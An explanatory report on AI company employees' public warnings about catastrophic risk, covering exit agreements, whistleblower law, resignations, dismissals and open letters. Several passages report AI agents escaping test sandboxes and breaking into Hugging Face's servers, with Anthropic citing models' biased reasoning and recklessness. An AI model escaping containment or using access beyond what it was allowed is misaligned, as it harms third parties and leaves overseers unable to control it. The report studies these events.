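# What AI company staff say about AI risk: resignations, open letters and surveys

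## What staff are free to say, and what a public warning can show

Frontier AI companies, or labs, build the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. Since 2023, a number of insiders (current and former employees of these companies) have publicly warned in resignation statements, interviews and open letters that the technology could lead to catastrophe.

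Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale, through misuse or loss of control. Misuse could include building a biological weapon with a model's help. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. Alignment researchers try to prevent loss of control by making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Some warnings also concern automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors.

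Executives, founders and heads of research at AI companies set their company's strategy and speak for it. Safety researchers work on alignment and test models for dangerous abilities, while a larger group of researchers and engineers makes the models more capable. Many other employees work in sales, law, recruitment or finance. The term "rank and file" covers everyone below the executives, founders and heads of research.

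Most rank-and-file staff say nothing in public about catastrophic risk. They may disagree with the few who warn about it, or they may agree but have too much to lose by saying so. Whether the warnings reveal what other staff think depends on why the others are silent.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees of technology companies routinely promise to protect trade secrets. OpenAI asked much more of people who left. It had them sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which an employee promises not to criticise the company. The practice became widely known only on 17 May 2024, when the news site Vox described the papers. Vox reported, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced, that leavers could never again criticise OpenAI or even acknowledge the agreement. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the company shares or share-like units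 they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) used that year show how the procedure worked:

1. A letter confirmed the resignation and told anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days in order to keep them.
2. The release itself became void unless the leaver signed within seven days.
3. In return for signing, the leaver kept the vested units. OpenAI offered no other payment.
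4. The leaver gave up legal claims against the company, including claims of retaliation and whistleblowing, and accepted arbitration in place of a court.
5. The leaver promised, with no end date, to make no disparaging or derogatory statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The leaver also promised to keep the terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser and immediate family.
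6. If OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees.

The leaver thus gave up the right to criticise in exchange for something they had already earned. The release still allowed a former employee to give information to a state or federal agency, and its ban on statements calculated to harm a reputation was narrower than a ban on all criticism. But few people with only a week to find a lawyer would risk that much money on the distinction. Vox also reported that when one leaver declined to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he could be shut out of future tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell their shares.

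The secrecy clause matters most for interpreting the silence of former staff. Until Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent out of contentment or because of a contract. He had nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

OpenAI retreated within a week. On 23 May 2024 it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also said it would drop the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and release former staff from existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had made the same promise in return. Sam Altman, the chief executive,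 apologised and said he had not known about the equity provision. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, disputed this in a court declaration, accusing Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025).

Some former employees then disclosed whether they had signed non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that collected their statements, lists several who never signed one. Beth Barnes, head of research at the evaluation organisation METR, reported that OpenAI had recently released her from hers, and another former employee confirmed signing the secret release agreement.

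The retreat left confidentiality obligations in place. The release defined proprietary information broadly enough to include policies, staffing and operational procedures, and staff had promised to protect such information when they joined. The technology newsletter Platformer, in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, suggested these agreements as one possible reason the public warnings of June 2024 contained so few specifics. A warning may therefore be vague because the person giving it knows little, or because they know a lot but are not allowed to share it.

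### Whistleblower protection

The United States has no single law that protects whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger at their own workplace. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protection for private-sector workers generally covers specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of lawbreaking. A person who thinks a new model is dangerous may have no broken law to report.

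California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has gone further. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted. Under the text the California Legislature enacted, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting, or use a contract to prevent one from reporting, a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's transparency rules. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report.

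The act defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

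The act protects only reports made to the Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a superior, or to another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, not to journalists or the general public. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If a case reaches court, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard that favours the employee, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

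However, few employees can use it. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes a safety team but excludes most other staff. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators also removed contractors from the protection when they amended the bill. Everyone else keeps the state's older protection for reporting violations of the law. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) argues that the narrow definitions could discourage people with reasonable concerns. She adds that California employees can already sue over dismissals that offend public policy, which has a lower legal threshold.

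A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would reach further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It would cover staff who report a "substantial and specific" threat to national security or public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay, according to *S. 1792*, on the bill tracker Legisletter. The tracker still listed the bill in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and Representative Obernolte's office published a discussion draft of a wider AI law with its own section against retaliation. All of these were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues,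 who favour stronger protection, reviewed them in August 2026.

### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which raised the question of whether its staff risk losing their jobs over contact with outsiders. The company publicly defended the decision on 9 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further detail.

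The researchers reject this. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident from July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes. Her account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary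 by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who are all critical of OpenAI.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the case on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

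OpenAI has not published evidence that would let an outsider decide between these accounts. SB 53 might offer the researchers little help, even if they count as covered employees, because it protects disclosures to a list of recipients that does not include outside evaluators such as METR or research groups such as Redwood. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement over safety. Whichever account is right, an employee who finds the researchers' version plausible has a reason to keep quiet.

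### Who joins, who leaves and who speaks

Contracts and the fear of dismissal keep some worried people quiet. This is an example of a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people who are heard differ systematically from those who are not. Three such effects make public warnings differ from the views of the whole staff.

People who believe that nobody should build advanced AI usually avoid companies that build it, so staff tend to be less worried than researchers elsewhere. But some people join because they fear the technology and want to make it safer. They tend to work in safety teams, so a visitor's impression depends on which staff they meet. In *Openness on OpenAI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the OpenAI people he had met as "dead serious" about getting AI right, but acknowledged that his contacts there were skewed towards those who focus on safety.

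If worried people leave faster than contented ones, former staff will be more worried on average than those who stay. Former staff are also freer to talk because the company can no longer fire them, although confidentiality obligations and unsold equity may still hold them back. Many people leave for a better offer or to found a start-up and never mention AI risk.

Among equally worried staff, some are much more likely to speak publicly than others. A well-known safety researcher has an audience and can probably find another job quickly, while a recruiter on a work visa has neither advantage, and journalists are less likely to ask for the recruiter's opinion. Employees who see no great danger have little reason to say so publicly. Some worried employees raise their concerns only internally. The House Democrats, citing The New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives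 months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. A count of public warnings at that time would have missed both employees.

A simple relation shows what these effects do to a count of warnings:

**expected warnings = number of staff × share who are worried × chance that a worried person speaks**

"Expected" means the average over many repetitions of the same situation. The numbers below are invented, for a company with 1,000 staff.

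| Worried staff | Share of all staff | Chance that each speaks | Expected warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| 500 | 50% | 1% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.5% | 5 |

An outsider who counts five warnings cannot tell these companies apart. Five sincere warnings show that at least five people are worried, but not how many more are. The number of warnings also varies by chance. If people decide independently whether to speak, a company where five warnings are expected will often produce three or seven.

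Some groups are also more likely to speak out than others, so the people who do may not be representative of everyone who is worried. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company has 50 safety researchers, 40 of them worried, and that each worried researcher has a 10% chance of speaking out. Of the other 950 employees, 200 are worried, and each of those has a 0.5% chance. The expected total is again five warnings, four from safety researchers and one from everybody else. Safety researchers would give four-fifths of the warnings but make up only a sixth of the worried staff.

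Changes in the number of warnings over time are just as hard to interpret. When OpenAI released former employees from their promises in May 2024, it probably made them more likely to speak without changing anyone's opinion of the risk. The dismissals of October 2026 may have made current staff less likely to speak. Warnings could rise or fall after either event even if the number of worried people stayed the same.

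A public warning can still be valuable as testimony. An employee who has seen a failed safety test may be right about the danger even if every colleague disagrees, and readers can judge the claim by examining the evidence behind it. To estimate how many colleagues share the worry, researchers must either estimate separately how likely worried staff are to speak out or ask silent staff directly.

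## Resignations and individual warnings, 2023 to 2026

People who resign over AI risk usually explain why, and some give up money to do it. Their explanations combine three claims: that AI may be catastrophic, that their employer is careless, and that they want to speak freely. A person can make any of these claims without the others. For example, someone may think AI could kill everyone but still trust their own company, or may think their company is careless and go on to do the same work for a competitor.

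### Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 after a decade there. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind today's AI. He told The New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

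When the newspaper's article appeared, Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected Google. He said he had not resigned to criticise the company, and added that it "has acted very responsibly".

He probably gave up little by leaving, since he was 75 and told the BBC that it was time to retire. He has since spoken widely about AI risk and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. His case shows that a leading researcher fears catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that Google was careless.

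### Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance, including forecasts of how AI would develop. When he resigned in April 2024, he wrote online that he had lost confidence that the company would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In June he told The New York Times that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity.

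Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. When he refused, he expected to lose nearly $2 million in equity, about 85% of his family's net worth. He kept the equity after OpenAI backed down that May.

He then helped organise an open letter on employees' right to warn the public, and founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He made all three claims, saying that he feared catastrophe, distrusted his employer and wanted to speak.

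### Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote (quoted in Lichtenberg).

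He gave up leading a prominent team, which OpenAI then dissolved. But less than two weeks after his posts, he announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the same research, so resigning did little harm to his career.

Leike called building machines smarter than people "inherently dangerous", but he left OpenAI for Anthropic, which was also trying to build them. His move suggests that he thought Anthropic was more careful, and a person who fears the technology can still prefer that careful people develop it. His resignation is therefore evidence about OpenAI more than about frontier AI work in general.

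### Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026

Jacob Coxon, then 27, had spent about three years in pretraining research, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a safety researcher, but Coxon described his work as pretraining. He is unusual among people who have resigned with a warning because he had been making models more capable.

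He announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026, according to most reports, including the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) gives the day as Monday.

Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of 2030. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard them express fear in private. Both statements appear in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Coxon also told Wired that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had helped prompt him, though he saw the problem as broader.

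"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He believed Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no competitor would be as responsible. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He was therefore criticising Anthropic for racing at all, which is a weaker claim than saying he saw it break its own rules.

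Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, shortly before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI.

Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). A few days later he welcomed a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to slow down. In October he was due to testify to the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, were also expected to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

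The table sets out the reasons each person gave.

| Person | AI may be catastrophic | My employer is careless | I want to speak freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Yes | No, he praised Google | Yes, his main reason |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes, OpenAI | Yes, he refused to sign the exit agreement |
| Leike | Yes | Yes, his main reason | Not a stated reason |
| Coxon | Yes | Yes, but he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety | Not a stated reason, though he urged colleagues to press for change |

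### Replies from serving Anthropic staff

Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly supported him while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one.

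Hubinger prefaced the 10% figure with "I personally think". The Next Web stresses that it was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events are not measurements. Axios explains that inside a lab, such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A CNN report, carried as KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, mistakenly gave his figure as under 10%. The same report describes a follow-up post in which he pointed to Anthropic's Risk Report, which says there is little chance that present AI could gain the power to do this. His estimate therefore concerns systems that do not exist yet.

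Hubinger's estimate also covers a longer period, running to about 2036, while Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, around four years away. So Hubinger's estimate is consistent with most of the danger coming after 2030. Coxon gave no probability when he wrote that AI developers believe AI "could" kill everyone, so a colleague who puts the chance at 1% could agree with him.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years. He added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Nolan notes that Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity, not for Anthropic. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

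Marks offered no data for his claim that senior staff worry more than junior staff. If he is right, one reason may be that senior staff know more about unreleased models and about how well safety methods work. Another may be that they were already worried when they joined, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and would have attracted people who shared their concerns. His claim also implies that an outsider who judged the whole company by its best-known researchers would overestimate how worried junior employees are.

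Anthropic answered more cautiously. A spokesperson told CNN that the company had always been open that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", and that it continued to build strong safeguards. Hubinger and Marks showed that at least some senior staff at Anthropic can voice extreme concern without resigning, though less senior employees may not feel able to.

### Other departures and ordinary turnover

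Other resignations match the three claims less closely. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024 after six years. He wanted more freedom to publish and thought he could have more influence from outside the industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He has since founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

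Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years. He said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble". Like Coxon, he warned about the whole industry, saying that no lab had a solution to alignment.

Mrinank Sharma led a research team at Anthropic that worked on safeguards against misuse. He resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, including AI. He also said he hoped to study poetry.

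Accounts of safety resignations also tend to include Sutskever, who left OpenAI in the same week as Leike. Lichtenberg writes that Sutskever resigned amid disputes over how much priority to give safety. But his public farewell message did not support the charge that OpenAI was careless. In it, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He then founded a competing company, Safe Superintelligence.

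In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 after several months of departures. He said people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated protest.

Some of these people would have left anyway. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks career data, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67% of its recruits for two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic. At OpenAI's rate, a group of 30 would lose about ten people in two years, or about four in eight months. By Kokotajlo's count, 14 of the safety staff left, which is more than three times as many if the departures took about eight months.

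The comparison is rough because SignalFire measured how long new recruits stay, while Kokotajlo relied on his own knowledge and his own definition of safety staff. OpenAI also dissolved the Superalignment team that spring, and competitors were eager to hire its researchers. The gap suggests that something was driving safety researchers out of OpenAI in particular. It does not show how many left because they feared catastrophe, and most gave no detailed public explanation.

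### Insiders who reject the warnings

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start AMI Labs, a company that pursues a different approach to AI. He did not resign over safety. He told Fortune that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

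LeCun regards the recent break-ins by AI agents as "totally preventable". He argues that the agents did what their developers asked and escaped because the companies' sandboxes, the closed environments in which they test software, were leaky. He also called Amodei "completely deluded". He says that many people in AI safety have an agenda, and blames effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

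His argument about sandboxes has some support. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports that Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, says the incidents so far have generally been security incidents. Anthropic at first described its own cases mainly as operational failures. After finding a fourth incident, it gave more weight to the models' behaviour, and concluded that poor test setups had given the models the opportunity and that biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to take it. Better sandboxes might have prevented all of these incidents, but that would not show whether companies could contain much more capable systems, which is what worries Hubinger and Coxon.

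In his remarks about effective altruism, LeCun discusses people's motives but not their arguments. He also has an interest of his own, because he founded a company that competes with the labs he criticises. Still, his seniority makes him an exception to the pattern Marks described. Marks wrote about AI developers in general, but he works at Anthropic, and the pattern may not hold at Meta.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works outside the largest labs and writes the newsletter Interconnects, disagrees with Coxon. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes seriously the possibility of AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure. He also disputes that AI research done by AI will lead to a runaway acceleration. He argues that models are superhuman at some tasks but have serious weaknesses in intuition and creativity, and that people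 still limit how fast a company can build the next model. He thinks insiders overestimate the returns from automated research partly because they bet on AI early and have been right many times.

### Whether leavers speak for their colleagues

People who resign may differ from those who stay, and most of the people described above worked on safety or governance.

The response to Coxon partly answers this objection. Coxon had worked on pretraining, and he told ABC News that conversations about the big risks came up "probably around a couple of times a week" wherever someone worked in the company. He said they had become more frequent in recent months. Lambert rejects Coxon's forecast but agrees that a substantial group of frontier lab employees share Coxon's views, though he is unsure whether they are a majority.

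Forlini also cites a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun attributes such distress to paranoia. Even if he is right about the cause, the report suggests that worry extends beyond the few who have resigned over it.

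The evidence makes it unlikely that Coxon was an isolated case, but it leaves open whether people like him make up a tenth of the staff or more than half. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety, so their support does not show what Anthropic's sales staff or product engineers think. Frequent conversations about risk do not show how worried people are, since they may discuss a danger in order to dismiss it.

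### What a costly resignation can prove

Some critics suspect that warnings of extinction are marketing, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful may raise its valuation or invite regulation that keeps smaller competitors out. VandeHei and Allen report this criticism, but they also say they spoke to dozens of people at the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that it was "demonstrably false" to call the warnings a corporate publicity stunt, because these concerns are decades old and predate OpenAI and Anthropic. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

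The marketing theory doesn't fit well with people giving up equity. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth, and Coxon left with no stake in Anthropic's success. If Coxon's accusations lowered OpenAI's value, he would lose money on the shares he kept. The simplest explanation is that both men meant what they said, though they also gained public attention, which some people value more than money. The financial evidence of sincerity is weaker for Hinton, who was ready to retire, and for Leike, who soon had a similar job.

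In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Newport does not name the engineer, so nobody can check exactly what the prediction was. But the anecdote illustrates how an insider can be sincere and confident about timing and still be wrong.

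Coxon also offered little that an outsider could verify. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon gave no documents and no examples of leaders ignoring a warning. The journalist Ian Krietzberg says Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he revealed nothing about either company's practices that wasn't already public. This criticism is fair if Coxon meant to expose wrongdoing, but his main argument was about the direction of the whole industry, and much of the evidence for that is public.

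Some of his statements deserve more weight than others. He heard his colleagues talk, so he is a good witness to what some of them believe. He is a weaker witness to whether two large companies act responsibly, since he saw only part of each and spent just four months at Anthropic. His experience helps him judge how fast models are improving, but no one, including him, has a track record of predicting events like AI killing everyone.

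Hubinger and Marks can each report his own view, so they confirm that some people at Anthropic fear extinction. Their agreement adds less support to the forecast itself, because colleagues see the same results and hear the same arguments, and may all repeat an error in their shared reasoning. The size of a warning's audience adds no support. Coxon and Leike gave similar warnings, but Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views and Leike's drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing and to people repeating what they see others repeat.

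## Open letters signed by employees

An employee gives up much less by signing an open letter than by resigning. Signatories keep their jobs, share the attention with colleagues and can sometimes withhold their names, so a letter can attract people who would never give an interview. But they all have to accept the same wording, so readers learn how many people were willing to sign it and little about what else each of them believes.

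### A Right to Warn, June 2024

Thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI gave up its exit agreements. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

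The signatories wrote that AI's risks ranged from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They argued that AI companies know much more than the public about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they know. They said that until governments oversee the companies, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from doing so. Whistleblower law, they added, is little help because it focuses on illegal conduct.

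They asked the companies for four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. To create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
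4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth commitment was the most demanding, because it would require companies to tolerate some leaks. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public.

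In a statement quoted by TIME, an OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The statement did not commit OpenAI to any of the four points. Google DeepMind did not comment.

Daniel Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI. But Platformer noted that the only concrete complaint he made in The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The letter is weak evidence that any company had done something dangerous. Its main complaint, that staff were not free to speak, is better supported, because OpenAI's own exit papers had just confirmed it.

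### The letter supporting SB 1047, September 2024

Three months later, a larger group backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. It would also have protected employees who spoke up about risks. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement supporting the bill. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the number at 113. By the end of the month, the bill's sponsors were citing more than 120 in the press release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

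The signatories wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers.

Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that 37 signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. About a third of the signatories were contradicting their employer in an ongoing political dispute. Their signatures are better evidence of conviction than those of Anthropic staff, whose company had said the bill was good on balance.

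Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

The largest letter by far is *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

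The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that AI capabilities would then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the American government for one thing: to back joint work between countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

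The signatories did not call for a slowdown now, and did not specify what the tools would be or when to use them. The statement does not mention extinction or make any demands of the signatories' employers, whereas *A Right to Warn* consisted almost entirely of such demands.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy has 1,134 signatories, including 267 who were anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. Notebookcheck reported more than 1,290 signatures by 30 July, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 on 2 August, so about 85% of the people he counted had signed by the end of launch day. The total probably depended more on how the organisers approached staff beforehand than on how staff reacted to the published letter.

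Most of the job titles on the list are technical, but it also includes recruiters, account executives, a lawyer at OpenAI and a content producer at Meta. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that October also signed, as did Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who were three of the seven named signatories of *A Right to Warn*.

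### What share of staff signed

To estimate the share of each company's staff who had signed by the evening of 28 July, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signatories by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Trask's figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | LinkedIn headcount |
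|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| Total | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

Trask counted signatories by searching the letter's web page for each company's name. This method can count someone twice if the company's name also appears in a comment. His figures are slightly higher than those in the saved copy, though new signatures may explain the gap. The error cannot be large, because Anthropic's share would be 9.6% with the 533 names in the saved copy.

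The headcounts are less reliable because LinkedIn can include former employees who haven't updated their profiles and miss current ones who have no profile. If it overstates a company's headcount, the true share is higher than Trask's figure.

The headcounts also include everyone from engineers to sales staff. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that go-to-market roles, which involve selling products and supporting customers, were increasing fast. The share of all employees who signed can therefore hide a large difference between researchers and everyone else. As a hypothetical example, if 2,000 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees did technical work and 450 of its 546 signatories were among them, 22.5% of technical staff would have signed, compared with 2.7% of the others.

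Trask's headcount for Google appears to cover only Google DeepMind, but the signatories he counted include people from other parts of the company, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. Excluding them would put DeepMind's share below 1.9%, though an outsider cannot tell how far below because many signatories gave only "Google" as their employer.

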